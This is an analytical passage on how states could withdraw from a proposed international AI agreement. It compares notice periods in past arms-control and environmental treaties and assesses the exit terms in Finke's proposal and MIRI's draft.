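A government deciding whether to join an agreement also has to consider how it could leave. Finke argues that this matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a government's view of the risks and benefits could change quickly. If leaving is too hard, a state may refuse to join or may break the rules. But if partners can leave at short notice, their promises offer little protection.

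Finke surveyed the exit rules in eight earlier agreements or sets of agreements. The table lists their notice periods and the states that have used the rules.

| Agreement | Notice required | States that gave notice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 (reversed) and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States |
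| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 year, after 4 years of membership | None |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after its first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | None |

Japan, North Korea and the United States each left an arms agreement because they wanted the weapons or defences it restricted. The American case is the closest to AI because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited a technology that was still developing. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and hostile states. China might reasonably expect an American president to leave an AI agreement for similar reasons. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice, rejoining in between, which shows how much a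 commitment can depend on an election.

The survey covers only agreements that states reached, so it cannot show how many governments would have stayed out if leaving had been harder. The states in it accepted very different notice periods, so AI negotiators have no standard to copy.

The four-month notice period Finke proposes is fairly short. In a study of 86 agreements that Finke cites, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far also took four months, so a member that gave notice when an outsider began building one would be free to exceed the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train. With the 12-month period in MIRI's draft, the outsider could train for eight months before the member was free to respond.

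Under MIRI's draft, members would deny chips to outsiders and, if necessary, destroy their data centres, so a member should have less need to leave. The draft also sets harsh terms for leaving. During the 12-month withdrawal period, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or send them abroad to places the Council approved. Afterwards, other members could still attack its AI projects if it seemed to be pursuing superintelligence. A middle power with a few data centres might accept these terms, but the United States has most of the world's AI compute and would be agreeing to give it up if it later withdrew.

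Scher and colleagues mention other ways to discourage withdrawal, such as giving the United States and China switches to shut down each other's clusters, or placing important clusters in third countries. The switches would at least bind both countries equally, but each would have to accept that its rival could shut down its clusters during an unrelated crisis.

Finke proposes a fixed five-year commitment. If members could not then agree on the conditions for easing the limits, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A cautious government might find a five-year promise easier to make than an indefinite one. But with a fixed end date, companies could spend the last year preparing to train much larger models and lobbying against renewal. Finke would drop the right to withdraw early if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The more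 completely the United States, China and their suppliers joined at the start, the less reason any of them would have to insist on a way out.
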